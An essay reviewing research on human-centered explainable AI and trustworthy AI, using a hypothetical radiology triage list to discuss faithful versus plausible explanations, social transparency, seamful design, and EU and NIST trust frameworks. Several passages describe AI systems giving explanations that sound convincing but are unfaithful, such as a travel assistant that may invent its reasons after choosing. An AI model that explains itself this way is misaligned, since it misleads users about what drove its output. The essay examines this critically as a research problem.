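Participants said the longer rationales showed planning. One had more confidence in the complete-view agent "because it thinks about future steps." But both sets of rationales accompanied the same moves, which human players had made. The researchers had fed those moves to the network to generate the rationales. Participants thus credited an agent with foresight only because of how the explanations were worded.

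### Faithful and plausible explanations

The studies measured whether people found the rationales plausible. Finding out whether an explanation is faithful to what drove the output requires testing the system. For example, the complete-view network might produce a rationale that mentions a truck outside the agent's window. If a developer removes the truck and runs the agent again, the agent's input stays the same, so its Q-values and move do too. The rationale is therefore unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. For the radiologists' list, a developer could blank out the highlighted part of a scan. If the urgency score hardly changes, the highlighting didn't show what drove the score.

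A faithful explanation may also fail to convince. The numerical robot came closest to showing what this kind of agent bases its actions on, but the 53 participants liked it least.

Ehsan and colleagues knowingly gave up faithfulness for speed and accessibility, and advised adding other kinds of explanation where people need a deeper account. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, defend approximate explanations in general, arguing that how accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to predict what a system will do next may manage with a rough rule, while someone diagnosing a fault may need the actual chain of causes.

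By that standard, the preference study gives reason for concern. People favored the complete view for mistakes, and one participant hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning." Faithfulness matters most for this kind of diagnosis, but the complete view could include things the agent had never received as input. A robot's owner who acted on such a rationale might try to correct reasoning that never took place.

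One option is to use a model simple enough for people to understand directly. Liao and Varshney accept that such models can perform as well as complicated ones when the data are well structured and the inputs are meaningful, as with blood pressure or age. The pixels of a scan are neither well structured nor meaningful in this way, so a hospital may have to rely on approximate explanations of a more complicated model. Liao and Varshney hold developers responsible for finding the limits of those approximations and telling people about them.

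### Three roles for human-centered work

Liao and Varshney describe explainable AI techniques as a toolbox and give human-centered research three roles. The first is to choose tools that fit people's needs. To identify those needs, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine categories. Six of these categories apply readily to the radiologists' list.

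| Category | Example | A way to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is case 15 so urgent? | Show which parts of the scan raised the score |
| Why not | Why is case 14 not higher? | Show which features kept its score down |
| How to be that | What would move this case to the top? | Find the smallest change that would do it |
| What if | What if another scanner had produced this image? | Change that one input and run the model again |
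| Performance | How often does the software miss an emergency? | Report error rates and the uncertainty of each score |
| Data | Which hospitals did the training scans come from? | Describe the source and coverage of the data |

The last two rows have little to do with the inside of the model, where most technical work on explanation has concentrated. The list of questions came from designers reporting what users ask, so it may leave out questions from people designers seldom meet, such as patients.

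The second role is to find out where existing techniques fail. Some failures affect how much people rely on a system, but explanations can also be a burden. In one study by Liao and colleagues, people labeled examples that a model had selected. Adding explanations lowered satisfaction among those who scored low on "need for cognition," a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Designers who assume that everyone will read and weigh every explanation are mostly designing for people who, like them, enjoy that effort.

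The third role is to supply theory. Tim Miller surveyed research in philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things to one another, and Liao and Varshney draw four points from this survey. People usually ask why one thing happened instead of another, give only a few selected causes, adjust an explanation to what they think the listener believes, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. The first point applies to a radiologist who asks why case 15 is at the top. The radiologist probably wants to know why it is there instead of case 14, which a colored region on one scan does not explain. Miller's work prompted many researchers to develop explanations that compare an outcome with an alternative.

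### The same explanation, read differently

If explainability depends on the recipient, the same explanation should affect different people differently. The *Frogger* participants' comments had already hinted at this, since those with technical backgrounds seemed to judge the rationales by different standards from the rest. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on two groups, one with a background in AI and one without.

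Both groups watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded explorers. As before, the robots made identical moves. One explained its moves in words, one only described them, and one displayed the Q-values. Participants compared the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they would give the robot a second chance.

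Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, though for different reasons, and the people with an AI background did so more. This is a problem for the view that faithful explanations are safe. The robot did base its choices on the Q-values, but they show only which action scored highest, not why it did or whether the table was any good. Expertise seems to have made people readier to see meaning in them. The result is compatible with Miller's point about probabilities and with the low ranking of the numerical robot in 2017, because people can find numbers unsatisfying and still take them as a sign of intelligence.

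Each group also used the explanations in ways the designers had not intended. Ehsan and colleagues describe a gap between the creators of explanations, most of whom know AI, and the consumers, most of whom don't. Creators who test an explanation on their colleagues may learn little about how it will work for other people.

Explaining AI to particular people doesn't necessarily mean giving every user a personal explanation. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) describes knowledge of how people's traits relate to their response to explanations as limited, although earlier studies had linked gender and education to preferences and trust. Some differences are easier to act on than others. For example, a radiologist who can't distinguish the colors of a heat map needs another format, regardless of personality.

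### What colleagues did with earlier advice

Some of what people want to know lies outside the model. In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan describes being hired by a technology company whose analysts ignored a new AI tool. The tool identified openings that people had forgotten to close in a firewall, the filter that protects a network. It was accurate and gave technical explanations, but the team's director assumed it needed a better model or better explanations.

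Ehsan followed Agre's steps. The team assumed the trouble lay in the algorithm, so Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people around it. Ehsan found that the analysts were worried about being blamed if the tool was wrong. They had no proper way to contest its advice, so ignoring it was the safest course. They wanted to see what their peers, who also had something to lose, had done with similar recommendations.

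Ehsan calls this social transparency. After the company added a version of it, engagement "shot through the roof." Ehsan gives no figures, and the account covers one company and comes from the person who proposed the solution. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean that people used the tool better. The diagnosis is still valuable, because no improvement to the model's explanations would have addressed the analysts' fear of taking the blame alone.

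Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), developed the idea by interviewing 29 people who use or build AI systems about an imaginary pricing tool. The tool shows a salesperson a recommended price and the factors behind it, such as sales quotas and what similar clients paid. The salesperson offers that price, and the client turns it down. A second version of the screen also shows what earlier salespeople did with such recommendations, who they were, and when and why they did it. The salesperson now sees that most colleagues rejected the recommended price, and that a director sold at a loss because the pandemic had cut the client's budget.

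The researchers concluded from the interviews that such records reveal three kinds of context: how the AI has performed, how people have made similar decisions, and how the organization works. Interviewees expected the records to help them judge when to trust the tool and to give them grounds for contesting it. Because they were reacting to a mock-up, the interviews cannot establish that the records would improve their decisions.

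In the hospital, a radiologist might see that two colleagues on the night shift had moved similar cases down the list, with the note "portable scanner, no injury." Even if nobody could inspect the model, this record would reveal a fault that the model's own explanations might never show. But the record could also spread one colleague's mistake through the department, or let a manager see who departs from the list most often.

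Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, answer the possible objection that none of this explains the AI. They argue that an explanation needs to cover the combination of people and software that produces the decision. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to follow the AI's advice, but less helpful to a developer who asks why the score was 0.9.

### Showing the gaps

Social transparency depends on somebody having already noticed a problem, whereas in seamful design, developers show people in advance where a system is likely to fail. The idea predates its use in explainable AI. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Weiser called for systems with "beautiful seams," and Matthew Chalmers and colleagues later turned this into a design approach that opposed the ideal of technology so smooth that nobody notices it.

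Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a map of the Wi-Fi coverage in a home. People without the map expect the connection to work everywhere and blame their laptop when it doesn't, while people who have the map can avoid the dead zones. In AI, a seam is a mismatch between what the designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system, for example when a developer trains a model on North American data and a customer deploys it in South Asia.

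Suppose the developer of the radiologists' list had trained the model almost entirely on adults' scans. A seamless design would rank a child's scan like any other, while a seamful one would mark it as a kind of case that was rare in the training data, so the radiologist would know to look at it early. *Sensible AI* (2022) similarly proposes that a diagnostic system prompt doctors to look at cases that resemble the patient's but ended in a different diagnosis. This makes it harder to accept the predicted diagnosis without thinking.

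The approach may also reduce misplaced faith in numbers. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) suggests asking people with an AI background what-if questions about the Q-values, so that they work out what the numbers imply instead of just trusting them. It describes seamful explanations as revealing what aids understanding and concealing what distracts.

Somebody must decide which gaps to show and which to leave hidden. No system reveals everything, as *PatchLens* notes, so hiding a gap is as much a design decision as showing it. A vendor who decides alone has a reason to show the harmless gaps and call the embarrassing ones distracting. If radiologists took part in the design, they could at least ask about children.

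### Explanations from language models

In early 2023, a relative in high school asked Ehsan whether ChatGPT could help with homework. To test it, Ehsan asked it to summarize a paper by Ehsan and Riedl. The summary was fluent, but it contained invented authors and publication details, and it described the paper's framework as having three dimensions instead of two. Ehsan almost missed the last error, despite being an author.

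The student needed to know which sentences to check. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that looking inside the model would help with that. Companies keep the parameters of the best-known models on their own servers, and even someone with full access would find billions of numbers. Learning what makes neuron 2142 respond would not tell the student which sentences to check. People can download some other models, but they would still have to make sense of the numbers. Researchers have begun to work on this problem too. *PatchLens* adapts techniques for tracing a network's internal computations so that people without expertise can use them. One such technique is activation patching, in which a person copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and sees how the output changes.

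Ehsan and Riedl prefer to probe the model from outside. Software could break a question into smaller ones that the user can check, and wrong answers to those would be a reason to doubt the main answer. They judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what it enables a person to do.

Language models also explain themselves in fluent prose when asked, which makes the old problem of the *Frogger* rationales much more common. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a man, David, who tells a travel assistant that he has a child with him and likes the outdoors. The assistant recommends a destination and, when he asks why, cites those two facts. David is satisfied, but the assistant may have chosen the destination on other grounds and put the reasons together afterward, and he can't tell from the conversation whether it did.

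Mathur and Desai's example of Margaret, aged 72, shows the opposite failure. Her health app has detected a worrying pattern, and when she asks what it was, the app lists her fatigue reports, average blood pressure and medication adherence score. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her, and she says nothing about it at her next doctor's appointment. Mathur and Desai argue that a conversational explanation should unfold over several turns, with room for follow-up questions. The scenarios are composites based on earlier research, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. They do suggest that this remedy carries a risk, because the conversational skill that would have helped Margaret also reassured David.

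### Agents, and when people want to know

All the explanations so far concern a single output, such as a score, a price or a move. An AI agent plans several steps, uses other software and changes things in the world. The 2026 CHI workshop on human-centered explainable AI focused on agents. Its organizers argued that users now need to understand the whole chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks involved and why a response takes time.

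Suppose the hospital replaces the ranked list with an agent. The agent finds signs of bleeding on a scan, moves the case to the top, pages a surgeon, reserves an operating room and postpones another patient's scan to free the staff. A highlighted region on the scan might fully explain the first step, but the radiologist who has to decide whether to stop the agent also needs to know that the other steps will follow, which can be undone, and who will wait longer.

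An agent could explain every step, but people might not read the explanations. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper for the same workshop, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) object to the assumption that people want whatever explanations they can get. They borrow Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people seek information for its instrumental value (will it help me act?), its hedonic value (how will it make me feel?) and its cognitive value (will it improve my understanding?). In this theory, people seek information when they expect a benefit, avoid it when they expect harm, and are otherwise indifferent.

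People can misjudge all three. Someone who overestimates their own control may keep asking a forecasting agent why it predicts a bad outcome that they cannot influence. Someone using an AI financial planner may skip the section on limitations because it would make them anxious. After some weeks with an assistant, a user may feel that they know how it works and stop reading its explanations just before it does something new. Beretta and Rinzivillo therefore expect that people may seek either so much explanation that they cannot finish the task or so little that they miss serious risks.

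Beretta and Rinzivillo present no new data, and their categories are flexible enough to fit almost any behavior after the fact. Someone who ignores an explanation may have expected it to be useless, unpleasant or redundant, and each needs a different remedy. Researchers would have to ask people what they expected before showing them the explanation to find out which applied.

They also leave open when an agent should explain itself. A full account of the plan before the agent acts may overwhelm a radiologist with twenty scans waiting. Explaining each step gives the radiologist a chance to intervene but interrupts the work. An explanation afterward can help establish who was responsible, but it comes too late to stop the agent from paging a surgeon or sending a patient home.

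## Trustworthy AI: what would justify trust

A radiologist may find an explanation clear and satisfying and still be wrong to follow the list. The *Frogger* studies showed that users' good impression of a system is weak evidence that the system is good. People who work on trustworthy AI ask what evidence would be better. Their answers depend on what they mean by trust, and some critics deny that a machine can deserve trust at all.

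### How trust, trustworthiness and reliance come apart

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a quality that would justify it, while reliance is the observable act of following the output. If all went well in the hospital, the software would rank cases well, the radiologists would be willing to depend on it, and they would follow its order. But these can come apart in several ways:

| Case | Trustworthy? | Trusted? | Relied on? |
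|---|---|---|---|
| A polished screen wins radiologists over to a list that ranks cases badly | No | Yes | Yes |
| A radiologist ignores a good list after bad experiences with an earlier product | Yes | No | No |
| A radiologist doubts a good list but follows it because the manager insists | Yes | No | Yes |
| A radiologist would gladly follow a good list, but during a trial everyone must read scans in order of arrival | Yes | Yes | No |

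*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without making them significantly more accurate.

People can reasonably distrust a good system. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that groups that have faced discrimination in the past may have good reason to doubt signals that others accept. They also note that citizens often have no choice about using a public service that involves AI. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of trust.

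Philosophers often use "reliance" in another sense. Annette Baier used it for dependence on objects, such as a stool that you expect to hold your weight. If the stool breaks, you may be hurt and annoyed, but it has not betrayed you. Critics of trustworthy AI think we depend on software in the same way.

### Trust that a contract will be kept

Jacovi and colleagues start from a definition of trust between people. A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and A accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. The purpose of trust is to anticipate B's behavior when the outcome is uncertain, so trust requires risk. A loan officer who uses AI credit scores trusts them only if the officer realizes that a score could be wrong and that the applicant might then default.

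Many experiments don't meet this requirement. Asking people whether they trust a model on an easy, harmless task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven text datasets common in research on explanations and judged only two or three demanding and consequential enough for studying trust. By the same standard, the *Frogger* studies measured impressions rather than trust, because participants only imagined depending on the robots.

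It also matters what a person trusts the system to do. Suppose a model labels scans "urgent" or "not urgent" and is right half the time, no better than a coin. Half of the patients are adults and half are children. The model is right for 80 percent of the adults and 20 percent of the children, which gives the overall figure:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

A radiologist who knows only that a model has poor overall accuracy has no reason to use it. If the radiologist also learns that the model is accurate for adults but not for children, they can use it for adults and ignore it for children, because they can now anticipate where it will be right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its average performance than on being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

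They generalize this with the idea of a contract, which they adapt from the philosophers Katherine Hawley and Jonathan Tallant. A contract is any behavior, stated or implied, that a person expects the system to maintain in a given context. The hospital's software might have one contract that a brain hemorrhage will always be among the first five cases, and another that the order will not depend on a patient's race. A radiologist could trust the software to keep one of these and not the other. Jacovi and colleagues like the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation for the developer. Their main definitions are:

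- A model is **trustworthy** to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- A person **trusts** the model to keep the contract if the person perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions.
- This trust is **warranted** if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the trust.

Under the last definition, trust can be unwarranted even when the model is accurate. If a vendor pays for both an accurate model and an attractive screen, and radiologists trust the list because of the screen, their trust is unwarranted. It does them no harm until the vendor puts a worse model behind the same screen.

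Warranted trust can arise in two ways. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The person must understand how the model actually reaches its output, and that process must match their idea of good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation therefore cannot provide intrinsic trust, however plausible it is. A faithful explanation may not be enough either. A patient with no view on how hospitals should rank scans would have little basis for judging the simple score from earlier, which adds points for bleeding, emergency arrival and waiting time.

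*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behavior, just as a patient might trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from real use or performance on a test set. The evaluation has to be trustworthy too, because a test is informative only if its cases resemble those the model will face. Test sets have the advantage that developers can build them for a particular contract, for example to compare error rates between racial groups.

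Jacovi and colleagues also propose a way to find out how much trust is warranted:

1. Measure people's trust in the model.
2. Make the model better or worse.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more users' trust changes when the quality of a system's output changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose radiologists working through old cases rate their trust in the list at 5.8 out of 7, and the rating falls only to 5.6 after researchers secretly scramble the order. Most of the trust must have come from something other than the quality of the list.

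This procedure can give the wrong result when trust rests on outside testing. If the radiologists trust the list because an independent laboratory approved it, scrambling the order afterward may not change their trust, and the procedure would classify that trust as unwarranted. Yet the laboratory would have rejected a worse model, so the trust did depend on the model's quality. A fair version would have to change the model before the laboratory tests it. Jacovi and colleagues describe methods of this kind as underdeveloped, and later researchers have focused more on measuring whether people follow a system only when it is right.

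The account also implies that some distrust is desirable. If the list fails for children, the developer should want radiologists to distrust it for children, because they can then safely use it for adults. A seamful design that marks children's scans as rare in the training data would encourage that distrust.

### The European and American lists

If people always trust a system to keep particular contracts, somebody has to decide which contracts matter. Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking them from the European expert group's guidelines, which move from general aims to specific requirements. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, with each component necessary but not sufficient on its own. As the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* explains, the group then derives four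 principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It bases its seven requirements on these principles.

The best-known American list is in the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. It names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which overlap with the European requirements but group topics differently.

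| European requirement | Closest NIST characteristics |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
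| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Human oversight comes first in the European list, and the European Commission describes three approaches to it. With a human *in the loop*, a radiologist could approve or change every ranking. With a human *on the loop*, the software would rank cases while a senior radiologist monitored it. With a human *in command*, the hospital would decide when to use the software at all, and could switch it off during a flu outbreak. NIST does not list oversight as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. Under its framework, the organization should instead define who oversees a system and document how they do it.

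The European guidelines include explicability among their four principles, but their requirements treat explanation only as a part of transparency, alongside traceability and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. NIST separates explanation from transparency and gives it a characteristic of its own. In NIST's terms, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user.

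A vendor might be able to claim all seven NIST characteristics for a hospital product that ranks cases accurately, securely and fairly, with good explanations, even if nobody could override it. The same product would fail the first requirement on the European list. The gap is smaller in practice, because a hospital that followed the rest of NIST's framework would also have to assign someone to oversee the software.

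Explanations can contribute to only some of the requirements, so even perfect HCXAI research would leave much of the trustworthy AI agenda unaddressed. Jacovi and colleagues matched each requirement with techniques that might help people trust a system to meet it. For the requirement that explanations be adapted to the user, they list several, including contrastive explanations and examples. They list none for fallback plans, rules on access to data, accessibility for people with disabilities or the ability to audit a system.

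The items can also conflict, and a single item can have several meanings. Fairness for the radiologists' list might mean that the software misses emergencies equally often in every group of patients, or that every group waits equally long. If one group has more emergencies than another, equal waits could require ranking its urgent cases lower. Jacovi and colleagues note that no solution satisfies all formal measures of fairness, so a vendor's promise of a "fair" list is indefinite unless the vendor specifies which measure it means.

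Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, question defining trustworthy AI through lists of criteria. Fairness, for example, is valuable whether or not anyone trusts the system, so showing that a system is fair does not by itself show that it deserves trust. The contract account connects the two, because a person can trust a system to be fair if its developers have undertaken to make it fair.

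Policymakers and researchers also emphasize different items. Toney and colleagues (2024) compared governments' definitions and frameworks of trustworthy AI with those of researchers. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study found the two groups use the relevant terms with different frequencies. Word counts cannot show whether the groups disagree or only describe the same concerns differently, but a regulator looking for evidence about a requirement may find little research published under that name.

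### Can an AI system be trustworthy?

Both lists assume that a machine can be trustworthy. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives an account that supports this assumption. It builds on Hawley's theory of trust and on the work of Jacovi and colleagues, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet that commitment.
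2. The commitment need not be a moral one. A courier may simply have agreed to deliver a parcel by noon.
3. Documents can set out commitments for an AI system in its intended use, such as a minimum accuracy or a limit on bias.
4. Whether the system meets these commitments is a matter of fact that people can investigate.
5. A system that meets them is worthy of trust for that use.

The argument is weakest in the step to the third premise. Unlike the courier, the hospital's software made no agreement. The vendor wrote the documents and would be the one to break a promise. Critics can therefore accept that the commitments exist and that people can check them, and still conclude that only the vendor can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

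The philosopher Mark Ryan, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, develops this objection by considering three accounts of trust. On the *rational* account, trust is a calculated bet that the other party will do as expected, whatever its motives. An AI system can meet this standard, but Ryan considers such a bet mere reliance, in Baier's sense. On the *affective* account, the trusted party must be moved by goodwill, which requires emotions. On the *normative* account, others must be able to hold it responsible. AI systems have no emotions and cannot bear responsibility, so they cannot be trusted on either of these accounts.

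Ryan also thinks that calling AI trustworthy is harmful because it diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If the hospital's software leaves a trauma patient at the bottom of the list, investigators can question the vendor, the manager and the radiologist. Blaming the software would not be useful, and saying it betrayed the patient's trust would only confuse matters.

Jacovi and colleagues agree that AI has no intentions of its own, but they still prefer to speak of trust because people attribute intentions to AI systems and so can feel betrayed by them. Sociologists call trust in a person justified if the person does not betray it. That standard is hard to apply to someone who was able and willing to help but then caught a cold and could not. An AI system has no will to assess, so Jacovi and colleagues ask only whether its capability caused the trust.

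This reply doesn't fully answer Ryan. People's habit of attributing intentions to software explains why they have an attitude like trust, but that attitude may be mistaken. Without will and responsibility, only capability remains, which Ryan would call reliability. The disagreement is largely about the word "trust". Both sides could ask for the same tests of the radiologists' list and regard confidence that comes only from a polished interface as a mistake.

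These accounts differ more on whom to examine. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in the developer as trust between people and leave it out of their model. But a patient can rarely judge the list and must rely mostly on the hospital and the experts who vouch for it. The European guidelines are broader. The expert group conceded that people do not normally call machines trustworthy, but it applied the word to every actor and process around a system as well as to the technology. Assessors who follow the guidelines would therefore examine the vendor and the hospital too, which partly addresses Ryan's worry about responsibility.

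Another complaint is that policies promoting both trust and transparency seem contradictory. *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decisions, argues that trusting others means being willing to rely on them without checking what they do. Transparency, however, is meant to help people check.

Checking a system's explanations is compatible with trusting the system if the checking comes first. A radiologist might study the explanations for a month, find them faithful and medically sound, and then check only every tenth case. The explanations would have supported trust by making constant supervision unnecessary. Ferrario and Michele Loi describe trust similarly. According to Mehrotra and colleagues' summary of their work, explanations may fail in their purpose when they do not reduce monitoring, or when they lead people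 to believe without justification that a system is trustworthy.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission turned trustworthiness into a rule companies could follow by treating it as the acceptability of risk. In a 2020 policy paper, the Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI. Its 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required any risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". A system that passed the assessment could go on the market as trustworthy.

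Laux and colleagues ask who decides what risk is acceptable, which is a value judgment. Under the proposal, developers would mostly decide, and they want to sell the system and could often choose whether to involve an outside auditor. Suppose the vendor of the radiologists' list decides that missing one hemorrhage in 2,000 scans is acceptable. That figure might be sensible, but the patients who bear the risk had no part in choosing it. Laux and colleagues call this paternalistic and contrast it with a participatory approach, in which laypeople help decide. Experts may know more about the probability of a missed hemorrhage, but it doesn't follow that they should have more say over how many are tolerable.

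They also doubt that the approach would produce trust. Studies have found that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust in institutions makes risks acceptable, citizens must trust the AI Act before it can reassure them. If acceptable risks produce trust, the results of using AI and the public's view of them will matter more than an expert's assessment.

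Laux and colleagues' deepest objection is that an assessment before sale divides systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones at a single point in time. They think developers and institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated controls, communication and accountability.

Ferrario describes a case that illustrates this objection. Software in an emergency department sorts patients into high and low priority. It has passed extensive tests when an outbreak of respiratory disease brings in unusually many older patients. The vendor retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes without the vendor's supervision. Accuracy stays stable, and the vendor insists that it is still the same system. But clinicians notice that different patients now get matching explanations, which are useless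 in conversations with families, and some no longer trust the software. Nobody can tell whether they are right from the certificate, which was issued before the outbreak.

Ferrario proposes recording a system's commitments in a trustworthiness profile and tracking over time how well it meets them, summarized as a single overall level. This would make the dispute in the emergency department easier to resolve, because anyone could see that the profile had changed. The overall level is less convincing. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to put different characteristics on a common scale. A small loss of accuracy might be worth a large gain in fairness, but that is again a value judgment, which a single number would hide.

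Others defend the use of acceptable risk. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) accept that judgments about risk involve values, but argue that these judgments can still support trustworthiness if they are reasoned, open and informed by the people affected. They mainly criticize the Commission's demand that developers reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost, because companies cannot keep reducing risks forever and have to stop somewhere. Under a similar rule for medical devices, the organizations that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a maker could stop, and some consultants advised companies to put their cost analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which allowed reasonable limits and required more openness about them.

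Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, also read the law more favorably. They describe certification as an assurance that lets a person do more than rely on a system, because public authorities oversee the certification process. Their reply works best for someone like the patient, who can't examine the software. But the assurance depends on the quality of the oversight, and it does not cover changes that hospital engineers make without telling anyone.

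These criticisms concern the 2021 proposal and later drafts. The final Act of 2024 still requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable, though developers must now reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". Article 1 also keeps the aim "to promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", so the questions of who judges a risk and how long that judgment holds still apply.

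### Ethics washing and what researchers measure

Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to look responsible without changing much. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had served on the European expert group, described the guidelines as ethics washing in a newspaper essay in April 2019. He objected that the group, under pressure from other members, had given up its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never permit. He also called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

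Mehrotra and colleagues warn of a less deliberate form, in which an organization may complete every procedure on a checklist without addressing the reasons for people's distrust. Companies also have little reason to disclose bad news. Correcting radiologists who trust the list too much would require the vendor to publicize the list's faults, which could reduce sales.

Checklists still have practical uses. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that legal compliance is often the reason a company starts and funds work on responsible AI. A checklist with specific items can also make it harder for vendors to bluff. An auditor could test a promise that the software will miss emergencies at nearly the same rate in every group of patients, but nobody can prove that a vendor has broken a promise to "respect fairness". Even a specific checklist doesn't answer Metzinger's complaint about the red lines,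 because no assessment of how well a system works can determine whether anyone should build it. Chancellor's practice of refusal addresses that question more directly.

Researchers could help by developing such tests, but they have not agreed on what to test. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed papers that the AIES and FAccT conferences published between 2018 and 2025. They found 241 that used the word "trustworthiness" and analyzed the 43 that contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of a system and met their other criteria. They compared these papers with the dimensions in an international standard on trustworthiness:

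| Dimension | Papers (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 21 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Explainability | 12 |
| Controllability | 5 |
| Robustness | 4 |
| Security | 4 |
| Safety | 3 |
| Reliability | 3 |

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that technical attributes dominate and that social and institutional questions, such as who decides what counts as trustworthy, get too little attention. The counts support this only if transparency and accountability are technical attributes. These can be technical, as when a paper reports a score for explanations, but they also concern what an organization discloses and who answers for mistakes. Robustness, safety and reliability, which are more plainly technical, are rare. The selection also favored measurable attributes, because Mehrotra and colleagues deliberately left out papers that discussed trustworthiness without measuring or modeling it. This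 would often have excluded theoretical work on power and institutions.

Other findings depend less on how one sorts the terms. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers did not explicitly check their approach to trustworthiness against objective evidence or under real conditions. Surveys were the most common method in the other nine. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers often confuse measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. A questionnaire on which radiologists rate their confidence in the list measures their trust, and a polished screen could raise the score.

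Mehrotra and colleagues recommend that developers of medical software define the criteria for trustworthiness with patients, especially those from underserved communities, and include patients and community health workers in deciding what counts as success. These groups may care about things that accuracy doesn't measure, such as whether a rural clinic can use the software without a good internet connection. The papers reviewed most often considered the trust of a system's users (20 papers), while 12 considered the trust of citizens.

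## Who counts as the human in each agenda

Each of the three agendas centers on different people. HCXAI researchers start from whoever receives an explanation, and HCML researchers start from the person who teaches a model or whose life provides its data. People who work on trustworthy AI think mainly of someone with rights, or of the public. In the hospital, the radiologist reads the explanations and can correct the order of the cases. The patient supplies the scan, holds the rights and waits for the scan to be read. The patient is therefore an affected person, someone who faces the consequences of a system's output whether or not they use the system.

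### Who gains time and who loses it

Ranking scans by urgency shortens the wait for some patients and lengthens it for others. Suppose four scans are waiting, each takes 30 minutes to read, and the last to arrive shows a blocked artery in the brain. In order of arrival, the patients wait 0, 30, 60 and 90 minutes. If software moves the last scan to the front, that patient waits 0 minutes instead of 90 and the other three each wait 30 minutes longer, so the total wait is still 180 minutes.

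This does little harm if the other three are healthy, but most products look for only one disease. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models what happens to everyone else. The researchers work at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States. In their simplest scenario, the software looks for blocked arteries, while other patients have bleeding around the brain, which no software looks for. A single radiologist takes an average of 30 minutes per scan and is busy 80 percent of the time.

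If the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand before opening a flagged one, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

$$W_{\text{no software}} = \frac{\rho S}{1-\rho}, \qquad W_{\text{flagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{1-\rho_1}, \qquad W_{\text{unflagged}} = \frac{\rho S}{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho)}$$

Here $S$ is the average reading time, $\rho$ is the share of time the radiologist is busy, and $\rho_1$ is the share spent on flagged scans. If the software is as accurate as the average FDA-cleared product, it flags about 6 percent of all scans, so $\rho_1$ is about 0.046. Patients wait 120 minutes on average without the software. With it, flagged patients wait about 25 minutes and unflagged patients about 126.

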